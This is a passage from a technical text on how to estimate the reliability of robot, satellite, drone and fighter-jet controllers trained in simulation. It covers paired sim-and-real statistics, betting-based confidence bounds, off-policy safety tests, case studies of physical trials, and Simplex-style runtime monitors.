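Physical trials provide evidence about the real machine, but there are rarely many of them. When a policy succeeds in all 20 of 20 trials, the 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate still extends down to 83.2 percent, according to *Physical AI*. Distinguishing a policy that succeeds 60 percent of the time from one that succeeds 70 percent takes about 356 trials of each. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, recommends about 100 physical runs to report a single success rate, which gives a margin of error of at most ten percentage points.

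Most robotics papers fall well short of that. Typical studies use 20 to 40 trials, according to Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. After each trial, someone has to record what happened and reset the scene by hand. The same policy can run thousands of times in simulation overnight, but simply pooling those runs with the real ones would outweigh the real results and carry over the simulator's errors.

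### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

SureSim, a method by Badithela and colleagues, uses simulated runs without assuming that the simulator is accurate. It relies on prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique for combining many easily obtained predictions with a few reliable measurements. For each physical trial, the testers recreate the same object in the same position in the simulator and run the policy there too. They calculate the simulator's average error from these pairs and subtract it from the score in a much larger set of simulated runs.

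Suppose a robot arm attempts 50 physical grasps and succeeds in 35, or 70 percent. In the 50 matching simulations it succeeds in 41, or 82 percent, so the simulator is 12 points too optimistic. In another 1,000 simulated scenes, the success rate is 78 percent. The corrected estimate is

$$78\% + (70\% - 82\%) = 66\%$$

This is lower than the raw 70 percent because the 50 physical scenes were slightly easier than average. The arm succeeded in 82 percent of them in simulation, compared with 78 percent in the larger set.

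The improvement in the estimate depends on how often the simulated and real outcomes in a pair disagree. Suppose they differ in eight of the 50 pairs, with only the simulated grasp succeeding in seven and only the real one succeeding in the other. The standard error is then about 5.6 percentage points, compared with 6.5 for the physical trials alone, so the 50 pairs give about the same precision as 68 physical trials without simulation.

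Now suppose the simulated and physical results disagreed in 16 of the 50 pairs, 11 one way and five the other. The average correction is still 12 points, but its standard error rises to 7.9 points. The 50 pairs now give only as much precision as 33 ordinary trials, so the testers would have done better to ignore the simulator. A simulator with a consistent error is therefore more useful here than one that is right on average but wrong about individual trials.

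Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, avoid most of that loss by scaling the correction according to how well the simulator predicts. With $n$ pairs and $k$ extra simulations, the variance of their estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right)\text{Var}(F)$$

where $F$ is the real score and $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated scores across the pairs. The factor in parentheses is what the simulator contributes. If $k$ is very large, the share of physical trials saved approaches $\rho^2$. A correlation of 0.9 saves up to 81 percent of the trials, 0.6 saves up to 36 percent, and 0.3 saves only 9 percent.

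| Trial | Pairs | Correlation | Physical trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm picks up unfamiliar objects | 60 | 0.72 | over 25% |
| Arm with a second policy, four starting positions | 60 | 0.59 | over 20% |
| The same, without the hardest starting position | 60 | −0.05 | none |
| Car's distance to nearest vehicle at intersections | 138 | 0.995 | 83% |
| Four-legged robot follows speed commands | 200 | 0.07 | almost none |

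The first three rows are from Badithela and colleagues and the last two from Luo and colleagues. SureSim saved less than would be expected from $\rho^2$, partly because it doesn't scale the correction and partly because its confidence intervals are valid for small samples. The simpler intervals in *Sim2Val* rely on an estimated variance. Badithela and colleagues tested that method by using one simulator as the "reality" for another, and found that, as they added simulations, its intervals could contain the true value less often than the stated confidence level.

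### Why the correlation varies so much

The two middle rows of arm trials use the same robot, policy and simulator, and differ only in whether they include one starting position that was hard both in simulation and in reality. Most of the correlation came from the simulator predicting that trials from that position would go worse. The remaining trials were all fairly easy, and the simulator could not predict which of them would fail. The correlation therefore depends on the tests as well as the simulator, and a developer could raise it just by adding some obviously hard cases.

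Even the higher figures required steps to control random variation. For the first row, Badithela and colleagues averaged five physical trials per object and 100 simulated ones, because single runs were too noisy to match. Policies of this kind also make random choices, so they used the same random seed in simulation and in the physical trials.

The driving result is the best of the five because the simulator reconstructed recorded drives from the car's own sensor logs, and the same driving policy controlled the car in both the recorded and simulated drives. The result shows that the reconstruction is good, but it is less informative about a new policy that would take the car somewhere the recorded drive did not go. The measures were also everyday ones, the distance to the nearest vehicle and the distance from the centre of the lane.

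The simulator was useless for the four-legged robot, so Luo and colleagues tried training a small network to predict the real error from the simulated error and the commanded speed. This raised the correlation to 0.62, at which 145 pairs would suffice in place of 200. But training the network took another 50 pairs, bringing the total to 195. *X4Val* (2026), a follow-up, develops the learned predictor further and splits the data so that every pair can be used for both training and estimation.

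Running more simulations cannot make up for a poor match between the simulator and the physical world. When Badithela and colleagues increased the number of extra simulations to 50,000, the confidence interval stopped shrinking at a width set by the 60 pairs. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same correction to fine manipulation, and there too the simulations reduce the random error and the pairs remove the bias.

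Paired trials are also of little help in estimating how often rare disasters happen. If 60 pairs produce no failures in simulation or on hardware, every correction is zero and the estimate is just the simulated failure rate. Yet 60 physical trials without a failure cannot rule out a real failure rate of one in 20. Luo and colleagues note that their method estimates averages and may miss safety-critical problems, and they would like to extend it to the worst cases.

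### Simulators that rank policies correctly

Some of the highest correlations in the literature are calculated with each policy as a single data point. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 between the scores of eight policies in a learned simulator, which generates video of what the robot would see, and their scores on a leaderboard of physical trials. This shows that the simulator can tell good policies from bad ones, but a simulator can do that perfectly while misjudging every success rate. In the reconstructed scenes of *DREAM* (2026), success rates were mostly 7 to 14 points lower than on the real robot, but comparisons between policies gave the same results.

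A ranking of two policies is enough for a developer to choose between them, but it does not give the failure rate of the chosen policy, which a certifier needs.

Simulators' rankings of controllers are not always reliable either. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators on five policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements, using 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 physical ones. The average rank correlation with reality, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.40 for the SIMPLER simulator, 0.575 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM. These figures are rough because, with only five policies, a random order would reach 0.7 or more about one time in nine.

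The averages also combine very different results for different kinds of variation. VLA-Arena ranked the policies perfectly under reworded instructions (1.0) but no better than chance under changed lighting or blurred images (0.0). A simulator can be trustworthy for one kind of variation and useless for another, so it would be wrong to call it validated in general. A small amount of extra training on REALM data raised REALM's average to 0.875, which suggests that some of the original mismatch arose because the policies had not been trained on images that looked like the simulator's.

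### Using simulators only to place bets

SureSim needs a matching simulation for every physical trial. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) drops this requirement, and its method remains valid however bad the simulator is. The method is based on a betting game that Dejavu, described next, also uses.

To test the claim that a policy succeeds exactly half the time, a tester starts with one unit of play money and bets on each physical trial before seeing the result. For example, a success might multiply the money by 1.5 and a failure by 0.5. If the claim is true, the tester breaks even on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most one in 20. Eight successes in a row would bring the money to 25.6 units, so the tester could reject the claim with 95 percent confidence. The tester then plays the same game against every other possible success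 rate, and the range of rates not rejected is the confidence interval.

The one-in-20 limit applies to the whole game, however long it lasts. The tester can therefore look at the results after every trial and stop whenever the interval is narrow enough. An ordinary confidence interval is not valid if the tester does this, because each look is another opportunity for the interval to miss the true value by chance.

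Chen and Weng's method uses simulators only to choose the bets. If the simulators correctly predict success, the tester bets on success and rejects low success rates sooner. If they are wrong, the tester loses bets and the interval stays wide, but false claims don't become more frequent. The method can combine several simulators, and as the trials go on, it gives more influence to those that better predict the physical results.

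On average, the intervals were 52 percent narrower than those of nine comparable methods. The advantage was 32 percent for up to 30 trials and only 10 percent for up to ten. The tests included a humanoid robot following joystick commands and a four-legged robot hit by a swinging weight. In the tests that replayed old results, including the swinging weight, the "simulators" were synthetic distributions with no physics, each supplying a guess at the mean and variance of the score. So the result supports the betting method but gives little evidence about whether physics simulators predict well. For the humanoid, three variants of a real physics simulator did about as well as much larger sets of synthetic guesses, and learned faster at the start.

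### Judging a new policy from the old one's records

All these trials require the new policy to control a physical machine, which is a problem if the policy might be dangerous. In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) consider a machine that already has a safe controller, which they call the baseline. Developers train a replacement in simulation and want to know whether it is safe before it sends any commands to the real machine. Tangri and Calliess's method, Dejavu, estimates this from recordings of the baseline controlling the machine.

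This requires a baseline that chooses its commands partly at random, with known probabilities. Suppose a delivery robot takes a fast route on 10 percent of its trips, and a new policy would take it on 20 percent. The log of 1,000 trips contains 100 on the fast route, 30 of which broke a safety rule, and 900 on the slow route, nine of which did. The new policy would make twice as many fast trips, so each of those gets a weight of 2. Each slow trip gets a weight of $0.8/0.9$, or 0.89. The estimated violation rate for the new policy is

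$$\frac{30 \times 2 + 9 \times 0.89}{1000} = 6.8\%$$

compared with 3.9 percent for the baseline. Statisticians call this importance sampling. The simulator has no part in the calculation, because the real world supplied the violation rates on both routes.

A controller makes a long series of choices, and the weight of a recording is the product of the probability ratios at every step, so even small differences from the baseline compound. If the new policy is 5 percent more likely than the baseline to choose each recorded command, the weight after 100 steps is $1.05^{100}$, or about 131. That recording would count as much as 131 ordinary ones, and the estimate would depend mostly on a few lucky or unlucky runs. If the policy is 5 percent less likely to choose each command, the weight falls to 0.006 and the recording adds almost nothing to the estimate.

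Dejavu therefore caps weights at about 2.72, which a weight exceeds after 21 steps if each step multiplies it by 1.05. During training, it also penalizes the new policy for differing from the baseline. It can approve a sequence of small changes, but a very different controller would need far more data or would fail the test even if it were safe.

Dejavu applies the betting game to the weighted costs to get an upper limit on the new policy's average cost. If this limit is below the permitted cost, the new policy is deployed. Otherwise, the baseline keeps running and collecting data until the limit is low enough, the data budget runs out or success looks unlikely.

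### One failure budget for unlimited updates

As in statistical model checking, repeated tests give unsafe policies more chances to pass by luck. Dejavu limits this risk by fixing a total allowance for error in advance. In the experiments, it capped the chance of approving any unsafe policy over the machine's whole life at 7.5 percent.

The method releases half of this allowance for tests against the first baseline, a sixth for tests against the second, a twelfth for the third, and so on:

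$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{6} + \frac{1}{12} + \frac{1}{20} + \dots = 1$$

With shares this small, later policies would need more and more data to pass. Dejavu therefore carries the share from a successful test over to the next one. This is valid because the budget only has to cover wrong approvals. The share is still available if the approved policy was safe. If it was unsafe, the guarantee has already failed, in a way the budget allowed for. After a long run of approvals, the allowance for each test settles at about 65 percent of the total instead of shrinking towards zero.

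If a policy is refused, the next candidate can be tested on the same recordings. The developers must not use those recordings, or the results of earlier tests on them, to design that candidate, because it could then overfit to chance features of that log.

### Dejavu against three other methods

Tangri and Calliess compared four ways of improving an initially safe policy on three tasks: a two-legged runner with a speed limit, a robot that must reach a goal while avoiding hazards, and a character crossing a small frozen lake. They repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds.

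| Method | Where the new policy trains | Test before release | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dejavu | Simulator | Old policy's records, any amount of data | Safe, and the most reward among the safe methods |
| HCPI (high-confidence policy improvement) | Production data | Old policy's records, fixed amount of data | Safe, but barely improved |
| CPO (constrained policy optimization) | Directly in production | None | Highest reward, but often over the cost limit |
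| SPiDR | Varied simulators, with a penalty where they disagree | None | Safe, with less reward than Dejavu |

SPiDR's record is better than the missing test might suggest, and it used no production data during the comparison. But the researchers had first tried several penalty strengths on three production seeds each, and preferred those that led to the fewest violations. A developer with a real machine could not do this without deploying some unsafe policies. Dejavu used the same settings for all three tasks, except for routine differences in data and training, but it needed a lot of data. The running task took 9.57 million steps on average, which would be 133 hours of operation at 20 commands a second.

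The "production" environments were also simulated. For the two robot tasks, Tangri and Calliess made the motors 10 to 30 percent stronger than in the training simulator and changed the mass and damping. For the hazard task, they delayed every command by one step. This is a fair test of the statistics, since they deliberately made the training simulator too optimistic, but it does not show how well the method works with faults that no simulator contains.

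"Safe" here means only that a policy's average cost is below a threshold, and the runner's threshold allowed it to exceed the speed limit about 5 percent of the time. Showing that accidents are rare takes far more data. Suppose the only cost is a crash, and the new policy may crash on at most one trip in a million. Dejavu's lower bound implies that a test with 95 percent confidence would need at least 16 million recorded trips on average, even if none ended in a crash. Testing the new policy directly would take about three million trips, so in this case the indirect test is safer but needs about five times as much data.

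### When the guarantee applies

Dejavu's guarantee depends on several assumptions about the machine and the data, but not on the simulator. One assumption is that the weights never exceed the cutoff. If they do, trimming them makes the new policy look safer than it is. Tangri and Calliess provide a check: the trimmed weights should still average 1. In the experiments they averaged 0.98 on the frozen lake, 0.92 in the hazard task and 0.80 for the runner.

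The assumption therefore failed to some degree every time. If the missing 20 percent for the runner were spread evenly over the run, the true cost could in principle exceed the estimate by 20, while the limit was only 5. The policies that Dejavu released were safe in practice, so the real error was probably much smaller, but the evidence that the runner was safe comes from the experiment rather than the theorem.

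The theorem also assumes that the machine's dynamics never change and that the recordings are independent. Gear wear violates the first assumption, because older recordings then describe a different machine. Recordings from a fleet of cars driving through the same storm violate the second. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that many production systems change over time and run without resets, and leave those cases to future work.

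Dejavu also needs a first safe policy to start from. In the robot tasks, this policy was trained in the simulator under a stricter cost limit, then run 256 times in production to show that it was safe. Those runs were an ordinary trial of an unproven controller, so Dejavu can reduce the risk of introducing later policies but not the first one.

### How official rules judge a simulator

Official rules on simulation call for a documented comparison with reality, but generally let an expert decide how close the match must be.

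NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, followed the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Foam had struck the shuttle's wing during launch, and engineers assessed the damage with a model called Crater, which was based on tests with foam pieces hundreds of times smaller. Under the standard, engineers rate a simulation from 0 to 4 on several factors, including the origin of its data, verification, validation, uncertainty and how much the results change when the inputs do. The top rating for validation requires agreement with data from the real system in its real environment, so a gap function measured against Gazebo would not earn it, because Gazebo is itself a simulator. The standard sets no general pass mark, because the rating required for a decision depends on what happens if the simulation is wrong.

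EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, lets manufacturers use virtual tests as evidence if they show that their simulation tools are credible. They must describe what the tools can do, how accurately they reproduce measured data, how sound the software is, what training users need, and whether the tools suit the vehicle's operating domain. The manufacturer proposes the accuracy measures and thresholds, and the approval authority judges them. The UN body that writes international vehicle regulations developed this framework. The UN body's newer rules on automated driving systems follow the same approach, combining virtual tests with track tests, road tests, audits and monitoring in service.

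Leaving the thresholds open is reasonable because the correlation changed so much when one starting position was dropped from the arm trials. A fixed requirement, such as 0.9, would encourage manufacturers to choose convenient test sets. But with open thresholds, an authority also has to ask which policy produced the comparison. Each retrained version may exploit different simulator errors, so paired results collected with one version are weak evidence about the next.

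## Physical trials of policies trained in simulation

Developers usually move a policy from the simulator to a real machine without bounding the simulator's error. They measure what they can, vary the rest in simulation, and then test the policy on hardware. This has worked for racing drones, a satellite, a robot inside the International Space Station and a fighter jet, but mostly in small numbers of runs.

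### Four ways to improve the odds

System identification means measuring the real machine and setting the simulator's constants to match. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) describe doing this for InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite built by the University of Würzburg and the Technical University of Berlin. They put a copy of the satellite in a vacuum chamber and recorded the noise of its gyroscopes and magnetometers. After launch, they found that the satellite was unexpectedly magnetic, so the Earth's magnetic field twisted it, and they estimated the strength of this effect from telemetry. But identification can only set constants that the simulator already has. InnoCube's simulator had none for the delay between switching on a motor and its response, which was up to 20 seconds in orbit.

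When a simulation's constants aren't known exactly, domain randomization draws a value for each from a range in every simulated run. James Wang, a flight test engineer on a US Air Force project called Have Remy, told Aerospace America that engineers hope the real world will be "some intersection of all the domain randomizations you've done in training".

The single-gain controller from the X-15 section shows how that hope can fail. Its aircraft had an instability constant $a$ and two actuator lags of 0.1 seconds. Suppose the designer varies $a$ between 1 and 4 in simulation but keeps the lags fixed. Any gain between 4 and 7.2 stabilizes every aircraft in the range, and training might produce a gain of 6. If the real lags are 0.2 seconds each, a gain of 6 is stable only when $a$ is below 1.13. The controller then fails on 96 percent of the range that it stabilized in simulation. Training would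 not have revealed this failure, because the lags never varied.

Randomizing more quantities over wider ranges helps with this but makes the policy more cautious. If the designer knew that $a$ was 1, any gain from 1 to 16.2 would work, but the wider range leaves only gains from 4 to 7.2. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) adds that very aggressive randomization can make training unstable, and that the technique gives no explicit safety guarantee at any width.

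A third technique uses a little real data to learn a correction to the simulator. Swift, which in 2022 became the first autonomous drone to beat champion-level pilots in head-to-head races, used such a correction. Its developers flew the drone in a room with a motion-capture system, which tracks position precisely, and trained the correction on the errors in the drone's own estimates. A learned correction is reliable only near the conditions in which its data was collected, so it may be wrong if the drone later flies faster.

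The last technique lets the policy infer its current conditions from recent experience. InnoCube's network receives two successive states and the last command, from which it can infer how strongly the satellite is responding. Han and Feng use a separate encoder network to summarize recent experience, and make the policy more cautious while that summary is uncertain. They also prove that if two environments call for different commands in the same state, and the wrong command lowers expected reward by at least $\delta$ in each, a policy that sees only the state must lose at least $\delta/2$ in one of them, however much data it trains on. But the encoder is also trained on simulated machines, so it may represent an unfamiliar fault as a familiar condition.

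### Racing drones

Swift flew indoors at up to 22 metres per second and estimated its motion with a stereo camera. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor from Delft University of Technology that used one ordinary camera and an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. It competed in April 2025 in Abu Dhabi, where the organizers supplied the drones and banned external tracking. The drones had to fly two laps through 11 gates with openings 1.5 metres wide. The Delft drone won the time trial and a knockout tournament against human pilots, and reached 28 metres per second.

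The drone's controller was a network with three layers of 64 neurons that set the motor commands directly, 500 times a second. In training, the team varied nearly all of the drone's constants by 30 to 55 percent, though they used ranges as narrow as 15 percent for the fastest policy. The camera's flexible mount shifted in every crash, so they used real data to recalibrate the camera. After a repair, they flew the course with one of the safer policies, then adjusted the assumed camera angles until the predicted gates lined up with those in the images.

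The most reliable policy, M23, succeeded in 38 of its 43 flights (88.4 percent). Bahnam and colleagues attribute most of the five failures to development work or hardware.

M17, the policy that won the time trial, completed five of seven flights. In both crashes, hard turns and vibration pushed the accelerometer past its 16 g limit, the drone's estimate of its own position became badly wrong, and the policy acted on that estimate. The team then changed the software to substitute a predicted acceleration whenever the sensor saturated, and all three flights with this change succeeded. Those successes are weak evidence that the change worked, because even if it had done nothing, there would have been a 29 percent chance that both crashes fell among the four flights without it. The replayed logs are better evidence, because the new software, given the data from a failed flight, correctly tracked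 the drone into the gate it hit.

The drone's camera cable caused two more crashes. It bent under high thrust and touched noisy electronics, which corrupted between 8 and 75 percent of the images across ten recorded flights. In a separate four-drone race, the Delft drone flew into another team's drone because it could not detect other drones.

The simulator predicted completion times well. It predicted crashes poorly, because it did not accurately model the errors in the drone's vision-based position estimates.

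*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses racing against other drones and a human pilot. The simulator incorporated real-world data, and the policies flew without further tuning. In the race arena, 42 cameras measured the drones' positions up to 400 times a second. This setup is good for studying racing tactics, but it removes the errors in position estimates that caused crashes in Abu Dhabi.

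### A satellite that turns itself

The InnoCube satellite's learned controller turns it to a commanded orientation by speeding up or slowing down three small flywheels called reaction wheels. During training, Djebko and colleagues varied the satellite's moments of inertia (its resistance to being turned) by 15 percent on each axis, along with its orbit, sensor noise and magnetic disturbance.

The first test took place on 30 October 2025, and the satellite settled in 114 seconds. The team had trained that policy with no limit on the satellite's rotation speed, but the operators had since decided to shut the controller down if the speed exceeded 20 degrees per second. The team therefore trained the policy further with a penalty for fast rotation and flew the new version in December.

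In two sessions the new policy made seven repeated turns and six varied ones. All 13 ended within one degree of the target on every axis and stayed there for at least 15 seconds. They took 75 seconds on average, compared with 42 in matching simulations. The slower turns are unsurprising because the real wheels had faults that the simulator did not include. The wheels responded late after being switched on, sometimes ignored commands near zero speed, and gave false speed readings.

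The satellite's standard controller got within one degree in only five of the same 13 turns. As Djebko and colleagues acknowledge, this comparison is weak because the mission needed an accuracy of only 17 degrees and nobody had tuned that controller to be more accurate. The scoring is also limited because the satellite measured its orientation only by adding up gyroscope readings, which the controller also used. A steady gyroscope error would turn the satellite away from its target while the record still showed a success.

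A separate program, the Safety Cage, monitored the wheel speeds and rotation rates and could switch the controller off. Switching it off was safe because InnoCube generates enough solar power even while tumbling. Each session could last at most 15 minutes. The Safety Cage never had to intervene.

### A docking failure on the space station

Astrobee is a cube-shaped robot, 30 centimetres across, that moves around the International Space Station with electric fans. On 27 May 2025, the US Naval Research Laboratory tested a learned replacement for the robot's standard motion controller. The team trained the controller on 10,000 simulated robots at once, using a curriculum of 22 levels (Stewart, Chapin and colleagues, 2025, *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*). Each level varied the target position, the orientation or the robot's mass a little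 more. The team varied the mass because it did not know whether the robot would be carrying a payload.

In simulation, the policy that later flew, which was trained with a curriculum, reached its target 92 percent of the time, while one trained without a curriculum did so less than 10 percent of the time. A third policy, trained with more variation in mass, did slightly better than the one that flew but never ran on hardware. The team then tested the chosen policy on a ground copy of Astrobee that floated on air across a granite table, where it could move in only two directions and rotate about one axis.

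In *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025), the robot had about seven minutes on the station for eight manoeuvres: an undocking, two rotations, a straight move, two approaches to the dock and two docking attempts. The first docking attempt failed when the position error passed a preset threshold, and the software automatically returned control to the standard controller, which held the robot still. An operator ordered a second attempt, which succeeded. Chapin and colleagues could not determine the cause of the failure from the available data, but they suspect that the robot misjudged its position because of the station's movement.

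The seven successes also depended on generous tolerances, since a manoeuvre counted if the robot ended within 10 centimetres and 20 degrees of its target. Chapin and colleagues acknowledge that the learned policy was less accurate than the standard controller.

Stewart and colleagues believe their other simulation results would also have held on the station, had there been time to test them. But eight manoeuvres are too few to show even that the 92 percent success rate held. At that rate, there was a 49 percent chance of at least one failure in eight. If the true failure rate was 30 percent, there was a 26 percent chance of seeing no more than one.

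### Fighter jets with safety pilots

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School has modified to run experimental flight controls. Learned controllers first flew it in December 2022, in 12 tests, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *DOD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*. Four organizations supplied the software. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major issues but some differences from the simulated results.

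Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, a developer's own account, describes one of these differences. The test pilots found the AI too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot, and suggested limiting its closing speed according to the distance. The engineers added the limit to the training, and Shield AI reports immediate improvements in precision and safety.

By September 2023 the aircraft was flying mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, and the two came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports 21 test flights in total and says the safety pilots never had to disengage the AI during the dogfights. Defense News (2024) adds that the two pilots aboard switched between AI agents to compare them.

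The Air Current describes another safeguard besides the pilots, a system proven in the late 1990s that monitors over 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one of them, the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. Because of this system, Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, considered every test no riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight, even though he called the AI "completely unproven". Neither Kohler nor DARPA says how often the system disconnected the AI, so a record of no pilot takeovers could still include any number of automatic ones.

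Have Remy, the project Wang worked on, tested evasion of simulated missiles in 2025. Lockheed Martin trained dozens of policies and put the best through increasingly detailed simulators, leaving at least five for about half a dozen flights. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports over 100 test points and describes the transfer from simulation as robust, but does not give the number of failures. Participants told Aerospace America that they wanted to know whether the aircraft flew as it had in simulation, and for the most part it did. They were not trying to measure how often it escaped, since escape was impossible in some scenarios.

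In April 2026 the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a real T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. This was a harder test than flying against simulated targets, because sensor errors could mislead the controller. DefenseScoop (2026) gives the same figures from an Air Force press release. Since 27 is the number of completed intercepts, calculating a success rate would also require the number of attempts.

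### What failure rates the counts support

For a policy that failed $x$ times in $n$ runs, the highest failure probability $p$ that the results do not rule out, with 95 percent confidence, is the solution of

$$\sum_{i=0}^{x} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

The left side is the chance of seeing at most $x$ failures. When $x$ is zero, this is the formula behind the $3/n$ rule. For M23, with $x = 5$ and $n = 43$, the formula gives 23 percent.

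| Trial | Runs | Failures | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing drone, policy M23 | 43 | 5 | 23% |
| Racing drone, policy M17 with the accelerometer fix | 3 | 0 | 63% |
| InnoCube, turns in December 2025 | 13 | 0 | 21% |
| Astrobee on the space station | 8 | 1 | 47% |
| X-62A intercepts, April 2026 | not published | not published | cannot be calculated |

The drone crashed five times and the satellite never failed, but the drone's trials support nearly as strong a claim because there were more of them. Even so, its 38 successful flights lasted only about 15 minutes in total.

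A certificate has to count hardware faults as failures, because the hardware flies with the policy and a loose cable can crash the drone whatever the network does. Removing all five failures, on the argument that the policy did not cause them, would leave 38 clean flights and a limit of 7.6 percent.

Even these figures are probably too favourable, because the formula assumes independent runs. InnoCube made its 13 turns in two sessions, with the same wheels and at similar temperatures within each session. If the possible causes of failure varied only between sessions, there would be two independent trials instead of 13, and the limit would rise from 21 to 78 percent.

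### Selection

Selective publication can make an accurate count misleading. Suppose 20 teams each test a policy that fails one time in five, and each makes 13 runs. Any one team has a 5.5 percent chance of a perfect record, and the chance that at least one team gets one is 68 percent. If only teams with perfect records publish, readers will see 13 successes out of 13 and know nothing about the other teams' runs.

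Nobody knows how many failed transfers go unpublished, but some attempts end before any flight. Djebko and colleagues mention an earlier project, HOPAS, that aimed to test a learned attitude controller on a European Space Agency satellite, but the AI had full control only in simulation and ground tests.

Teams also choose which policy to fly. Have Remy narrowed dozens of policies to a handful, and the naval laboratory flew one of three. Discarding bad policies is sensible and makes the flights safer, but the results then describe the selected policy and give little idea of how often the training method produces a good one.

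Trial results also depend on what is counted. InnoCube's score covers how accurately the satellite holds its final position but not the turn itself, partly because unmodelled disturbances made the turns hard to compare. In a race, a win does not necessarily mean that the drone finished the course. The published results for the final of the Abu Dhabi tournament show no finishing time for the winning drone or its human opponent.

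Software changes between flights make it even harder to add up the runs. Kohler reports over 100,000 lines of changes to the X-62A's flight-critical software across 21 flights, or nearly 5,000 per flight. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the safety system lets engineers fly a policy, update it from the flight data and fly the new version within hours. Lockheed Martin did the same during Have Remy, but The Aviationist (2026) found it unclear whether the flights were a repeated cycle of retraining and testing or a single sequence. The 100 test points could therefore belong to five policies or to many more. Even with only five policies, 20 points each and no failures, the upper limit on each policy's failure rate would be 14 percent.

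A development programme needs quick changes because each flight exposes something to fix. For a trial to support a failure rate, however, the developers would have to freeze the software, set the conditions and number of runs in advance, and publish every result, including the runs they blame on hardware. M23's 43 flights come closest to this, although the team was recalibrating cameras and repairing drones throughout the competition.

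### Faults that only the hardware revealed

Physical trials are much better at finding faults than at measuring how rare they are. One crash is enough to show that a fault exists, and these trials exposed several that the simulators did not include: a saturated accelerometer, a camera cable that bent under thrust, and reaction wheels that did not respond to commands.

Most of the diagnosed failures began in the sensors, the wiring or the position estimate rather than in the policy, which then responded to bad information. Randomizing mass and drag does nothing about such faults unless the simulator also includes them. The X-62A's aggressive approach, by contrast, came from behaviour that training had rewarded, and pilots objected to it only when they experienced it in flight. During Have Remy, to turn left, a policy banked right and pushed the nose down instead of banking left and pulling,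 which left the crew floating out of their seats. Aerospace America does not describe this as a failure, but a requirement written for human pilots might never have covered it.

A longer series of trials can find rarer faults. A fault that affects one flight in ten has a 99 percent chance of appearing at least once in 43 flights, while a fault that affects one flight in a thousand has a 4 percent chance. A short series will therefore expose most of the common faults, which the developers can fix. Most of the remaining faults will be too rare for the trials to have found, and some will eventually occur in service.

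## How a runtime monitor bounds an unverified controller

Proofs and trials will miss some faults, so engineers add a monitor that can take control away from the learned controller during operation. The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and others at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s. The learned controller runs the machine, and the monitor switches to a simpler, trusted backup before the machine reaches a state from which the backup could not recover it.

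### From factory upgrades to learned controllers

In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) sought to make software upgrades safe. They describe a factory whose line manager rejected a proven process improvement because the last change to the control code had stopped production. Running the program on several computers and taking a majority vote does not help, because every copy has the same design errors. Upgrading a minority of the computers also has no effect, since the others outvote them, while upgrading the majority lets any new bug control the output.

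Their alternative was to run old and new software side by side and let the new software control the plant only while the plant stayed within safe limits. They demonstrated this by balancing a pendulum with a personal computer and inviting the audience to put bugs into the control program. The bugs could not make the pendulum perform worse than it did under the original controller.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a fast one. The fast program may rearrange the list but not add or change items, and a short verified routine checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does.

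A controller's command is harder to check, because there may be no independent standard for the right command. Sha's solution is to accept a command if the backup could still stabilize the machine afterwards, even if a better command existed. His example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in states from which the secondary one could take over. Crenshaw (2008), in a doctoral thesis that Sha supervised, describes Simplex more generally as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

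### The recoverable set

The monitor must act before anything unsafe happens, because a machine can be undamaged but already unable to avoid harm. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it in time.

The recoverable set contains only the states from which the backup can keep the machine safe from then on. For a car at distance $d$ from a wall, moving at speed $v$, with a backup that brakes at $b$, these are the states with

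$$d > \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

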